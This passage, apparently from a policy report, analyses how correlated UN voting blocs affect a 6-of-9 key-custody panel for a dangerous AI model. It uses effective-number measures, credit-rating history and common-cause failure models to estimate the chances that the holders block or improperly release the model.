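|---|---|---|
| Agreements, with γ above 1 | US, UK, France, Japan | China, Russia, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
| Agreements, minus direct yes–no disagreements | UK, France, Japan | US, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
| Yes and no votes, linking states to resolutions | UK, France, Japan, Russia; and China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia | US |

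Britain, France and Japan stay in the same group throughout. The United States leaves the group once outright disagreements count against it, more than twenty years before the American changes of 2025. China and Russia are never in the same stable group, and in the last network they are in opposite groups.

Enemies can also vote alike. Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2018), in *Disunited Nations?*, point out that Greece and Turkey had the closest ideal points of any NATO members in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus. India and Pakistan's were almost identical in 1999, when they fought a war in Kargil. But both pairs gave openly hostile speeches to the General Assembly in those years.

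Pomeroy and colleagues combined votes with speeches from the General Debate, in which governments choose their own subjects. To compare speeches, they used a language model that places words with similar meanings near each other, and measured how far the words of one speech would have to move to become those of another. They then grouped states by speech similarity and combined these groups with existing voting clusters to search for joint blocs, meaning sets of states closely linked across speeches and votes. For 1974, four voting clusters and many small speech clusters became two joint blocs. The search found joint blocs in only 12 of 30 years.

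They also tested how well their blocs predicted which states would enter armed disputes, an outcome outside the data used to form the blocs. The joint blocs improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by about 20% over vote clusters, although accuracy was still low. Speech clusters alone did far worse than vote clusters. Better prediction is a stronger reason to combine sources than neat groupings, and a panel's designers could run a similar test with sanctions or joint vetoes as the outcome.

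*Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* instead links each country to the resolutions it supported between 1990 and 2000, then adds GDP per person for countries and subject categories for resolutions. A weight, α, sets how much this extra information counts. The method condenses the data into a few coordinates for each country and groups countries with similar coordinates. The paper tries three, four and five groups and settles on three: one around the United States, one around China and one in between.

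The groups were very stable from year to year. On an index where 1 means identical groupings, consecutive years scored between 0.69 and 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 for the same method without the extra data. Part of that stability is probably artificial, since a country's income changes slowly even when its foreign policy changes quickly. The method also chooses α to make the groups as compact as possible, but compact groups aren't necessarily politically meaningful.

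Income explains most of the disagreements between the groups and ideal points. Gulf states voted much like China but often landed in the middle group because they were rich. Poland and Hungary began to vote more like Western states but stayed in the middle group for much of the decade because they were poorer. North Korea often shared a group with South Korea because the researchers had no income figure for the North and used a regional average. None of this suggests that income belongs in a table for key-holders, since two rich states have no particular reason to withhold a key together.

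The results differ in number as well as membership:

| Input | Period | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Voting agreement | 1991–2008 | Two main groups |
| Votes and speeches | 1974 | Two joint blocs, from four voting clusters |
| Yes votes, income and subjects | 1990–2000 | Three |
| Distance between voting records | 2000–2025 | Six |

The last row, Gülay's, is the only one that includes recent votes. Its grouping method, k-means, requires the analyst to set the number of clusters, as the three-group method does, so its six clusters are not evidence that the world has become more fragmented since the 1990s.

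### Whether formal coordination makes one decision

Treating several allies as one bloc assumes that regular consultation leads to a common decision. The European Union is a good test of this assumption, because its members have coordinated foreign policy under treaty rules since the 1990s. They decide on EU sanctions jointly, but each government still decides its own vote in the General Assembly.

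Portela, Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Does CFSP co-ordination foster convergence?*, examined EU members' votes on nuclear weapons from 1979 to 2022. Nuclear weapons are a demanding subject because members have long been deeply divided on it, and like key custody, it concerns control over a dangerous capability. They found that convergence hardly increased, although the level of consensus remained stable, whereas standard accounts of EU foreign policy predict that years of coordination bring governments closer together.

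EU members consult one another but still divide over nuclear weapons because their interests differ. France has its own nuclear weapons, most members rely on NATO's, and a few campaign for disarmament. EU members broadly supported a recurring UN resolution on disarmament commitments until 2015, when its sponsors added language delegitimising nuclear weapons. Over the next five years, only Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta and Sweden among EU members voted for it.

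An average cohesion score can hide two stable blocs. Suppose 27 members split 22 to 5 on every resolution, with the same five always on the other side. Then 69% of pairs agree, but each group votes as one, so the 27 votes amount to two decisions. If a different five dissented each time, the average would still be 69%, but no pair would be permanently divided. The average cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot replace the pairwise table.

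For a panel, the legal rule matters more than how often governments consult each other. If the EU held one share and the Council had to authorise its use, the share would represent one decision. If France and Austria each held a share, their EU membership would not justify a correlation near 1, even though the two governments consult constantly.

### Correlations for the example panel

No source provides comparable figures for all 36 pairs, so the table below combines the available evidence with judgement. The values are illustrative correlations for withholding a share.

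| Pairs | Low | Central | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with UK or France | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Votes in 2021, NATO and sanctions, reduced for 2025 |
| US and Japan | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Defence treaty and sanctions on Russia |
| UK and France | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | NATO, matching sanctions and shared voting groups |
| Japan with UK or France | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Sanctions and shared voting groups, but no defence treaty |
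| China and Russia | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Assembly votes and conduct in the Security Council |
| Each of the other 29 pairs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Assumption |

The figure for China and Russia depends on how often they would agree by chance, which Andersson does not estimate. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, their corrected score would have fallen from 0.54 in 2018 to 0.34 in 2024. At 60%, it would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.18. The high value allows for their closer coordination in the Security Council.

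The last row is the weakest estimate. Some rivals may have negative correlations, while a threat from a powerful state could raise the correlations of other pairs well above 0.3. A single value for 29 pairs also does not account for the old southern voting group.

All three columns pass the validity test, with smallest eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Turning the correlations into blocs requires a cut-off. If two holders share a bloc when their correlation is at least 0.4, the central and high columns each give one bloc of four, one of two and three separate states. In the low column, only Britain and France share a bloc. Raising the cut-off to 0.45 would separate China and Russia in the central column. Grouping also exaggerates the pattern in the table, because it treats a correlation of 0.5 as 1 and one of 0.1 as zero.

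### Two scenarios

Two groupings are useful for later calculations. They differ only in whether the United States acts with its allies.

| Scenario | Blocs | Separate holders | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies together | US, UK, France and Japan; China and Russia | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| United States apart | UK, France and Japan; China and Russia | US, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

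The four allies have long acted together, which supports keeping them together here. They were in the same voting group in every session from 1991 to 2008, and all four sanctioned Russia. In 2022 Britain ranked third and France tenth among all countries for voting coincidence with the United States. The United States also has defence treaties in force with the other three.

The case for separating the United States is more recent. Fortune (2025) reported that it broke with its European allies on three UN resolutions about Ukraine in February 2025. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Unmoved by U.S. Pressure, Asian States Support Ukraine’s UNGA Resolution* lists Japan among the 93 members that supported Ukraine's text, which the United States opposed. The grouping from 2003 suggests that the other three had stayed together without the United States before. However, a later administration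 could reverse the recent changes, and a government that votes differently from its allies may still join them in cutting off an attacker's access to a model.

Separating the United States also weakens the reason for grouping Japan with Britain and France, because Japan's defence treaty is with the United States and not with either of them. In an East Asian crisis, Japan might follow the United States, which would create two blocs of two instead of this scenario's bloc of three and one separate state.

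Both scenarios group China and Russia together, but the evidence for this is mixed. Wedel and Nurullayev (2026) describe Russia as heavily aligned with China since before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Andersson found no case from 2018 to 2024 in which the two cast opposing votes in the Security Council, although resolutions on which one of them abstained rose from 4% to 17% of the total. The Parliament of Australia's *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape* lists two draft resolutions on Syria that both countries vetoed in July 2020. A veto is the closest UN equivalent to withholding a key, but one veto would have blocked each draft, so the second state gave up little by adding its own. The evidence against grouping them is their falling agreement in the Assembly, their split over military AI and a treaty that contains no promise of defence.

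Treating India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as separate holders could also be wrong. All three shared China's voting group from 1991 to 2008, and Wedel and Nurullayev find that developing and emerging economies still tend to vote more with China than with the West. Applying the older voting groups directly would give blocs of 4, 4 and 1, with Russia alone. But when Macon and colleagues applied a stricter standard for agreement to the 2003 session, the southern group broke up while the northern one survived. The three states also have no defence treaty with China or with one another, and no record of joint sanctions, so shared votes are the only evidence for treating them as a bloc.

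## Calculating the effective number of independent key-holders

An effective number summarizes the panel's 36 correlations in one figure, the number of independent holders that would show the same variability or concentration as the real group. Other fields have several such measures, and three of them suit key-holders. These three agree in simple cases but can differ widely in others.

All three can be calculated from a full correlation table. For nine holders the table has 81 cells, because it includes each pair twice and each holder's correlation of 1 with itself. The sums below run over all 81 cells.

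### Kish's effective sample size

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview neighbours, whose answers tend to be alike. Kalton, Brick and Lê trace the standard solution, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, to Leslie Kish, who coined the term "design effect" in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual survey design, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

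If a survey interviews b households in each village, and ρ is the correlation between households in the same village, the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)ρ. With 20 households in each of five villages and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the survey of 100 households is only as precise as one of 51 households chosen at random.

A panel of key-holders can be treated as a single village. Suppose each of n holders refuses a request with probability p. If they decide independently, the share of holders refusing has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If their decisions are correlated, the variance is p(1 − p)Σρᵢⱼ/n². The effective number, D, is the number of independent holders whose variance, p(1 − p)/D, would be the same:

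D = n²/Σρᵢⱼ = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

Here ρ̄ is the average correlation between different holders. The refusal rate cancels out, provided that it is the same for every holder.

In the first bloc scenario, states agree perfectly within blocs and not at all between them. The table then contains 16 ones for the four allies, four for China and Russia, and one for each of the other three states. The sum is 23, so D is 81/23, or about 3.5. If the United States acts apart from its allies, the sum falls to 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 and D rises to 81/17, or about 4.8.

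Enlarging the panel also has a limited effect, because D approaches 1/ρ̄ as n grows. If every pair correlates at 0.5, nine holders have an effective number of 1.8, and giving a key to all 193 UN members would raise it only to 1.99. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that when a very large group votes on a question with a correct answer, a suitable voting rule will almost certainly find that answer if the average covariance between voters (the unscaled version of correlation) becomes small as the group grows. He also cites work by Dietrich and List showing that, if all voters rely on a few unreliable sources, even a huge electorate is no more reliable than those sources. Key-holders who all relied on the same safety test would have that problem.

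### Counting blocs as if they were parties

Political scientists needed a different kind of effective number. A parliament with two large parties and one tiny one has three parties, but it works more like a two-party system. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *“Effective” Number of Parties*, proposed a count that reflects the parties' relative size. Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, gives the formula as

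N = 1/Σs²

where s is each party's share of the seats or votes. A result of 4.14, in an example from Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, means that the system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size.

For a panel, s is each bloc's share of the keys. In the first scenario, the shares are 4/9, 2/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9, so N = 1/(23/81) = 81/23, the same as before. The second scenario also gives the same result as before, 81/17.

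Laakso and Taagepera's number equals Kish's effective size when holders always agree within blocs and act independently across them. When groups differ in size, Kalton and colleagues replace b in the survey formula with Σb²/Σb, an average that gives larger groups more weight. For the first scenario this is 23/9, or 2.56. If members of a group always agree, ρ is 1 and the design effect is also 2.56, so the effective size is 9/2.56, or 3.5, the same as Laakso and Taagepera's number.

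The party measure uses only the blocs' sizes, so it does not reflect how closely their members agree. If the correlation inside each bloc were 0.5 instead of 1, Kish's measure would rise from 3.5 to 5.1, while the party measure would stay at 3.5.

### The participation ratio

The third measure uses the table's eigenvalues, the variances along its independent patterns. If a few patterns account for most of the variance, the holders have few separate ways of differing. The participation ratio is

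PR = (Σλ)²/Σλ² = n²/Σρᵢⱼ²

where λ stands for the eigenvalues. The two forms are equal because the eigenvalues of a correlation table add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared correlations. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits the measure to Bell and Dean (1970) and Gao and colleagues (2017).

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies this ratio to survey respondents' answers to 15 questions. The ratio would approach 15 if the variation were spread evenly over 15 patterns, and 1 if all the answers moved together. It also changes smoothly between whole numbers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k, and that shrinking one of the k slightly gives a value between k − 1 and k.

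In the first scenario the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, followed by four zeros. Their squares add up to 23, so the ratio is again 81/23. All three measures agree because every correlation in the scenario is either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither.

### Where the measures disagree

Partial agreement and opposition separate them.

| Panel of nine | Kish | Laakso and Taagepera | Participation ratio |
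|---|---|---|---|
| Blocs of 4 and 2, three separate states | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Blocs of 3 and 2, four separate states | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Every pair correlates at 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 or 9 | 3.0 |
| The blocs of 4 and 2 always oppose each other | 11.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| The same six states always agree | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The party measure is of little use for a panel with no clear blocs. When every pair of the nine holders correlates at 0.5, for example, the result depends entirely on the cut-off for forming blocs. It is 1 if a correlation of 0.5 is enough to put all nine in one bloc, and 9 if it is not, because each holder then stands alone.

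Kish's 1.8 means that the holders tend to refuse the same requests. If each holder refuses 20% of requests, the number of refusals per request has a standard deviation of 1.2 when the nine holders decide independently and 2.7 when their decisions correlate at 0.5. With that correlation, many requests would meet almost no refusals and a few would meet many.

The participation ratio is higher because it counts differences between holders that don't affect the number of shares available. One eigenvalue in this table is 5 and the other eight are 0.5 each. The large one represents a tendency to approve or refuse together. The other eight represent patterns in which some holders become more willing and others less, while total willingness stays the same. A quorum counts shares regardless of who supplies them, so 1.8 is the better guide to how nine such holders would behave.

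Kish's measure is the misleading one when blocs oppose each other. The correlation between the blocs is −1, which lowers the sum of the table from 23 to 7 and raises D to 11.6, more than the number of holders. This arithmetic is correct, because the six states always supply either four refusals or two, so the total varies less than it would with nine independent holders. But one bloc can supply all four refusals needed to block under a 6-of-9 rule, so a D of 11.6 is not a sign of extra safety.

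The participation ratio drops to 2.1 because a single division between two opposing blocs determines six of the nine decisions. The ratio would also be 2.1 if those six states always agreed, because squaring the correlations removes their signs. The risk of improper release is very different in the two cases. Six states that always agree could use the model by themselves, whereas two blocs that always oppose each other would never contribute their shares to the same release.

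Survey researchers can mostly ignore this difficulty, since Kalton and colleagues consider negative correlations possible but unlikely in practice. They are more plausible among rival governments. Perfect opposition is still an extreme case, because if all holders refuse equally often, each must refuse half of all requests. If each refuses only 20%, the lowest possible correlation is −0.25, which occurs when the two blocs never refuse the same request. Kish's measure would then be 4.3 and the participation ratio 3.4.

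It is therefore sensible to start with Kish's measure and calculate the participation ratio as a check. If Kish's measure is much higher than the participation ratio, some holders are probably offsetting one another, and the analyst should look at the table itself. The analyst should calculate both measures separately for withholding and for improper release.

### Moody's diversity score

The credit-rating agency Moody's used the same idea to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds that might default together and sell claims of different priority on the pool. Junior claims bear the first losses, so senior claims lose money only if many borrowers default at once, much as a quorum fails only if enough key-holders refuse at once.

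From 1996, Moody's modelled the real pool as a smaller number of identical, independent bonds, and called that number the diversity score. Fender and Kiff (2004), in *CDO rating methodology*, describe the original version, which grouped companies by industry and gave less credit for each additional company. Two equal holdings in one industry counted as 1.5, four as 2.3 and six as 3. They calculate that this amounted to assuming a correlation of 20% to 30% within an industry and none between industries. If the first scenario's blocs were industries, the nine states would score 2.3 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.8, nearly twice the 3.5 that results from perfect agreement.

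A later version used explicit correlations. Gluck and Remeza (2000), in *Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs*, derive it by choosing the number of independent bonds that gives the same mean and standard deviation of returns as the real pool. For bonds of equal size and rating, the result is n²/Σρᵢⱼ, which is Kish's formula. They also give a version for bonds of unequal size, which would suit a panel whose members hold different numbers of shares:

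D = (ΣFᵢ)²/ΣρᵢⱼFᵢFⱼ

Here F is the size of each bond, or the number of shares each state holds. If nine states decided independently but one of them held three shares, there would be 11 shares and an effective number of 121/17, or 7.1.

The formula was sound, but Moody's had little evidence for the correlations. The pools contained securities backed by mortgages, car loans and other debts, and such securities had rarely defaulted. Gluck and Remeza acknowledge that no one could measure default correlations without default data. Their assumptions came from discussions with the firm's analysts and "a considerable degree of common sense". The highest correlation they assumed was 40%, and they rarely assumed more than 15% for pairs of investment-grade securities.

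They also left the overall economy out of the score, treating many types of security as uncorrelated even though a recession would hurt them all. They allowed for recessions by raising the assumed default rates instead. A diversity score therefore didn't measure how many independent risks would remain in a severe recession.

### What the 2008 crisis showed

Moody's later estimated correlations from data, but this did not solve the problem. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, the data came from a period of rising house prices and very few missed mortgage payments. After further adjustments, Moody's estimated that two mortgage-backed securities were less correlated than two securities backed by credit card or car loans.

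When house prices fell across the country, the mortgage securities failed at roughly the same time, and holding mortgages from many regions gave little protection. Moody's eventually adopted a correlation assumption two to three times as high as before the crisis. The agencies also erred by relying on their own earlier ratings of the securities in each pool. The errors were not entirely innocent, because assuming lower correlations allowed banks to sell more of each pool with a top rating, and the agencies depended on those banks for revenue.

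Even a small-looking change in correlation can matter a great deal in a large pool. Nickerson and Griffin (2017), in *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, studied a related product, collateralised loan obligations. The agencies assumed a default correlation of 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 afterwards, while Nickerson and Griffin's own estimate was 0.12. For a pool of 100 equal loans, the formula gives:

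| Correlation | Effective number of loans |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.03 | 25 |
| 0.12 | 8 |

Estimates of the correlation between key-holders have similar weaknesses. The data come mostly from routine diplomacy, much as Moody's data came from years of rising house prices, and a common shock could raise correlations that had been low for decades. Governments promoting a panel would also have a reason to prefer low estimates, because these make their design look safer.

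### How errors in the correlations affect the result

Putting the panel's low, central and high correlations into the formulas gives a wide range:

| Measure | Low correlations | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kish | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Laakso and Taagepera, with a cut-off of 0.4 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Participation ratio | 7.8 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

The party measure is the same in the central and high columns because the blocs don't change, even though every correlation rises. Kish's central figure of 3.7 is close to the first scenario's 3.5 largely by coincidence. The scenario overstates agreement inside the blocs and leaves out the weak correlations between them, and these two errors nearly cancel.

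Those weak correlations have a large effect on the result. Only seven pairs have estimates based on evidence, while the other 29 share an assumed value. If the 29 stay at 0.1 and the seven move from their low to their high values, Kish's measure falls from 4.3 to 3.2. If the seven stay at their central values and the 29 move from 0 to 0.3, it falls from 5.0 to 2.4. Better evidence about pairs such as India and Japan, or Brazil and Saudi Arabia, would therefore narrow the range more than further study of NATO.

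Errors do the most damage when the average correlation is low. The slope of Kish's formula is

dD/dρ̄ = −(n − 1)D²/n

so the effect of a small error grows with the square of the effective number. For nine holders, raising the average correlation from 0 to 0.1 lowers D from 9 to 5. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers D only from 1.8 to about 1.6. A panel that seems highly independent thus has the least certain score.

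The uncertainty in D also depends on whether the errors in the correlations are related. Suppose every central correlation has a margin of error of 0.15 either way, roughly the sampling margin calculated earlier for a correlation of 0.5 and 95 votes. If the 36 errors are unrelated, most of them cancel and D has a range of about 3.4 to 4.0. If all the correlations are 0.15 too low, the true figure is 2.5, and if they are all 0.15 too high, it is 7.2. Collecting more votes reduces the unrelated errors but not an error that affects every pair, such as one from using peacetime votes to predict decisions in a war. An error of this kind ruined the mortgage estimates.

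The participation ratio is also biased in small samples. Two unrelated states will rarely show a correlation of exactly zero, and squaring turns both positive and negative errors into apparent connections. Over N decisions, the squared correlation between two unrelated states averages 1/(N − 1). Nine unrelated states would score about 8.3 instead of 9 after 95 votes, and only about 4.8 after ten. Ten sanctions decisions could therefore make nine independent governments look as connected as those in the second bloc scenario. Kish's measure largely avoids this bias because it adds the correlations without squaring them.

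### Why the effective number cannot replace n

Putting 3.5 in place of 9 in the quorum rule gives wrong answers. The formula for the smallest blocking coalition, n − m + 1, would give 3.5 − 6 + 1, or −1.5 holders. Reducing the threshold in proportion avoids a negative number, but the result is still wrong. Rounding 3.5 up to four and keeping a two-thirds threshold gives a 3-of-4 rule, under which it takes two holders to block and three to collude. But in the first scenario, one bloc can block by itself and two can collude.

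Part of the trouble is that the effective number matches only the mean and the variance, while a quorum depends on how often refusals reach a particular number. Fender and Kiff show how much this can matter with a pool of 60 equal bonds worth $600 million in total. They compared the diversity-score method with a simulation that kept the correlations between bonds. For one set of correlations, with a reported score of 18, the results were:

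| Losses absorbed before the senior claim suffers | Expected loss, diversity score | Expected loss, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.546% | 1.546% |
| $25 million | 0.229% | 0.288% |
| $50 million | 0.017% | 0.068% |

The two methods give the same average loss for the whole pool, but for the senior claim, which only a severe run of defaults can reach, the simulated loss is four times as high. (For the correlations listed, the formula gives a score nearer 16, but using 16 raises the last estimate only to about 0.024%.) Moody's knew of the problem and raised its assumed default rates to compensate. It later added a method that represented correlation directly because, it explained, many simultaneous defaults were more likely in pools concentrated in one kind of asset.

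Panels with the same effective number can also contain different coalitions. Trinity College Dublin gives the same warning about parliaments, where a value of 3.00 can come from three parties, five, eight or 23. Suppose the nine key-holders formed blocs of three, three, two and one, instead of a bloc of four, a bloc of two and three separate states. The squares of the bloc sizes would still add up to 23, and all three measures would still give 3.5. Under the 6-of-9 rule, two blocs would still be enough to collude. But no single bloc would hold the four shares needed to block, so a shutdown would take two decisions instead of one.

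## How blocs change the coalitions that can block or collude

Under the 6-of-9 rule, any four holders can block use of the model and any six can collude. The number of separate decisions needed to do either depends on how the shares are divided among blocs.

| Panel | Bloc sizes | Decisions needed to block | Decisions needed to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent states | 1 each | 4 | 6 |
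| Allies together | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| United States apart | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the United States, Britain, France and Japan act as one, their four shares are enough to block. With China and Russia, they have six, enough to collude. If the United States acts independently, the other three allies need one more state or bloc to join them to block. To collude, they need two more, for instance the China–Russia bloc and India.

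Both collusion figures assume that American allies and the China–Russia bloc would release a model together, which may be unlikely. Without that partnership, the four allies would need two of India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, so collusion would take three separate decisions. If the United States decided separately, it would take four. Blocking needs no such partnership, because rivals can withhold their shares for different reasons.

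The five states outside the allied bloc of four can never release the model against the allies' wishes, because they hold only five shares. Any bloc that can block alone has the same protection. The other states lack it, including India, because the eight shares held by others are enough to release the model without it.

### The chance of a block or an improper release

Decision counts show which outcomes are possible but not how often they would happen. To estimate how often, we assume each holder has a 20% chance of withholding its share from a given request. In the bloc scenarios, members of the same bloc always act together, and the blocs decide independently of each other.

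With nine independent holders, the chance that exactly k withhold is

P(k) = C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from nine. The chances of zero, one, two and three refusals are 13.4%, 30.2%, 30.2% and 17.6%. They add up to 91.4%, which leaves 8.6% for four or more.

When the allies act as a bloc, they withhold 20% of the time and can block alone. In the other 80%, blocking requires China and Russia to withhold (a 20% chance) along with at least two of the three separate states (a 10.4% chance). The total chance of a block is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.104, or 21.7%.

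The same arithmetic applies to an improper release if each holder has a 20% chance of joining one. If all holders acted independently, at least six would join 0.3% of the time. If the allies act as a bloc, every release needs their shares and two more. The allies join 20% of the time. China and Russia, also acting together, supply the other two shares 20% of the time. When they do not, at least two of the separate states do so 10.4% of the time. The chance of an improper release is therefore 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.104), or 5.7%.

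When the United States is counted separately from the two blocs, there are four cases: neither bloc acts, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. The table shows how many of the four holders outside the blocs must also act in each case.

| Blocs that act | Chance | Separate holders needed to block | Separate holders needed to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | None (100%) | 1 (59.0%) |
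| UK, France and Japan only | 16% | 1 (59.0%) | 3 (2.7%) |
| China and Russia only | 16% | 2 (18.1%) | 4 (0.16%) |
| Neither | 64% | 4 (0.16%) | Impossible |

Multiplying each case's chance by the percentage in brackets and adding the results gives 16.4% for a block and 2.8% for a release.

| Panel | Four or more withhold | Six or more join a release |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent states | 8.6% | 0.3% |
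| Allies together | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| United States apart | 16.4% | 2.8% |

Blocs roughly double the risk of a block, but they multiply the risk of a release by nine or more. The effect on release is larger because a release takes six holders while a block takes two, and six holders are much less likely than two to make the same choice independently.

The 20% is an assumption, and it is probably far too high for a secret breach of a custody agreement. If the chance were 2% per holder, a release would happen about once in 200 million opportunities with nine independent states, and about once in 2,400 if the allies acted as a bloc. The rarer the act, the more the result depends on the blocs. The blocs come from evidence about withholding, so the release figures also depend on the assumption that the same states would act together in a secret breach.

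Panels with the same effective number can have different chances of a block or a release. The previous section's alternative panel, with blocs of three, three, two and one, has the same effective number as the panel with the allies together, but its chance of a block is only 15.5% and its chance of a release is 5.3%.

### Shocks that reach every holder

Governments may make the same decision because they belong to the same bloc, but a forged safety report might also persuade all nine at once. Engineers call this kind of problem a common-cause failure. For example, they may install several pumps or sensors so that one can fail safely, and then a flood disables them all.

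The usual way to model it is the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, sets out in lecture slides. It splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to shared causes:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), and β = λ(common)/λ

Because a shared cause disables every component in the group, β is also the chance that a failed component has failed together with all the others. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β, with about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals.

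For the panel, suppose a shock makes all nine holders act on 2% of requests. To keep each holder's total chance at 20%, its chance of acting on the other requests must be q, where

0.02 + 0.98q = 0.2

This gives a q of 18.4% and a β of 0.02/0.2, or 10%. The chance that at least four of nine independent holders act at the lower rate is 6.6%, and the chance that at least six do is 0.19%. So:

P(at least 4) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.066 = 8.4%

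P(at least 6) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0019 = 2.2%

The risk of a block falls slightly, while the risk of a release rises about sevenfold. If all nine holders join, the release is a shared mistake rather than collusion against anyone, but the model still gets out. Each pair of holders has a correlation of only 0.08, which an analyst could easily dismiss as noise.

The slight fall in blocking comes from holding the total at 20%. Rausand criticises the beta-factor model for this convention, because reducing the shared causes in the model automatically raises the independent failure rate, and analysts often forget to correct for it. If the 2% shock were added to an unchanged 20% chance on ordinary requests, the risk would be 10.4% for a block and 2.3% for a release. An agreement that removed a source of shared error would probably not change the holders' other reasons for acting, so the second calculation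 is the better guide to what it would achieve.

In the binomial failure rate model, a shock need not affect every component; each one fails with some probability. Suppose shocks come on 4% of requests and each holder then has a 50% chance of acting, with each holder's total chance of acting again 20%. The risk of a release is 1.2%, about half the figure for the all-or-nothing shock. Kelly and Hemphill, in a study for the US nuclear regulator, compared ways of estimating such models from sparse simulated data. The binomial estimators did best for extremely rare common-cause failures, but they could underestimate the danger when failures did not follow the binomial pattern. The beta-factor estimates erred on the side of caution. A panel of governments would have even sparser data than a power station, which is a reason to prefer the beta-factor model.

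A shared cause can also affect only some of the group. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* gives an example with three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 share a location and a maintenance team, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. The method therefore puts pump 1 in two groups, with joint failures making up 3.9% of the total in one and 0.1% in the other. Japan is in a similar position because a crisis might activate its treaty with the United States but not its voting ties to Britain and France, or the reverse.

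More realistically, bloc members would follow one another only some of the time. If the four allies all withhold together on one request in nine, and each independently withholds 10% of the time otherwise, each ally still withholds 20% of the time overall, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. If China and Russia withhold together on one request in eleven, and each independently withholds 12% of the time otherwise, their correlation is 0.4. These correlations are close to the central estimates for the panel. The chance of a block is then 15.2%, compared with 21.7% for perfectly united blocs, and the chance of a release is 3.1% instead of 5.7%. Blocs that are only partly united therefore add about half as much risk as perfectly united ones, but a release is still ten times as likely as it would be if the states acted independently.

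### The same correlations with different risks

Average correlation alone does not determine the chance of a block or a release, or even show which of two panels is safer. In the East Asian crisis considered earlier, Japan follows the United States, so the panel has three pairs and three separate states. Its average correlation is 0.083, almost the same as the 0.082 produced by the 2% shock. But its chance of a block is 14.4%, compared with 8.4% under the shock, and its chance of a release is 1.8%, compared with 2.2%.

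A complete table of pairwise correlations does not determine how often a majority will vote yes. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) gives an example with three voters who each vote yes half the time, with zero correlation between any two. In one version, either all three vote yes or exactly one does. These four possible results are equally likely, so a majority votes yes only 25% of the time. In the opposite version, either nobody votes yes or exactly two do, and a majority votes yes 75% of the time. Independent voters would produce 50%. A government that voted yes only when the other two cast matching votes would produce the first version, and comparing governments two at a time would not reveal it.

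Kaniovski describes several ways to fill in the probabilities that the correlations don't determine, and they produce very different results for the panel. In the next table, each holder acts 20% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.2.

| How the decisions are linked | Four or more act | Six or more act |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to all nine | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| Each holder influenced by those before it | 18.5% | 6.0% |
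| Links between pairs only | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| Lowest possible | 2.9% | 0% |
| Highest possible | 43.2% | 17.3% |

The shock in the first row hits one request in 21, and on the rest each holder acts 16% of the time.

The figures for holders that influence one another come from an urn model, which Berg developed for juries. The urn starts with 4 red balls and 16 blue ones. Each holder in turn draws a ball, acts if it is red, and returns the ball with five more of the same colour. The first holder has a 20% chance of acting. If it acts, the next holder's chance rises to 9/25, or 36%. The model might suit a panel whose members announce their decisions one after another.

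For links between pairs only, the calculation uses a formula by the statistician Bahadur, which assumes that no group of three or more has any connection beyond its pairs. It multiplies the independent probability of t holders acting by

1 + (ρ/2pq)[t² − t + p(n − 1)(np − 2t)], where q = 1 − p

With the values used here, the chance that exactly four holders act is 2.3 times what it would be if they acted independently, and the chance that exactly two act is a twentieth of what it would be.

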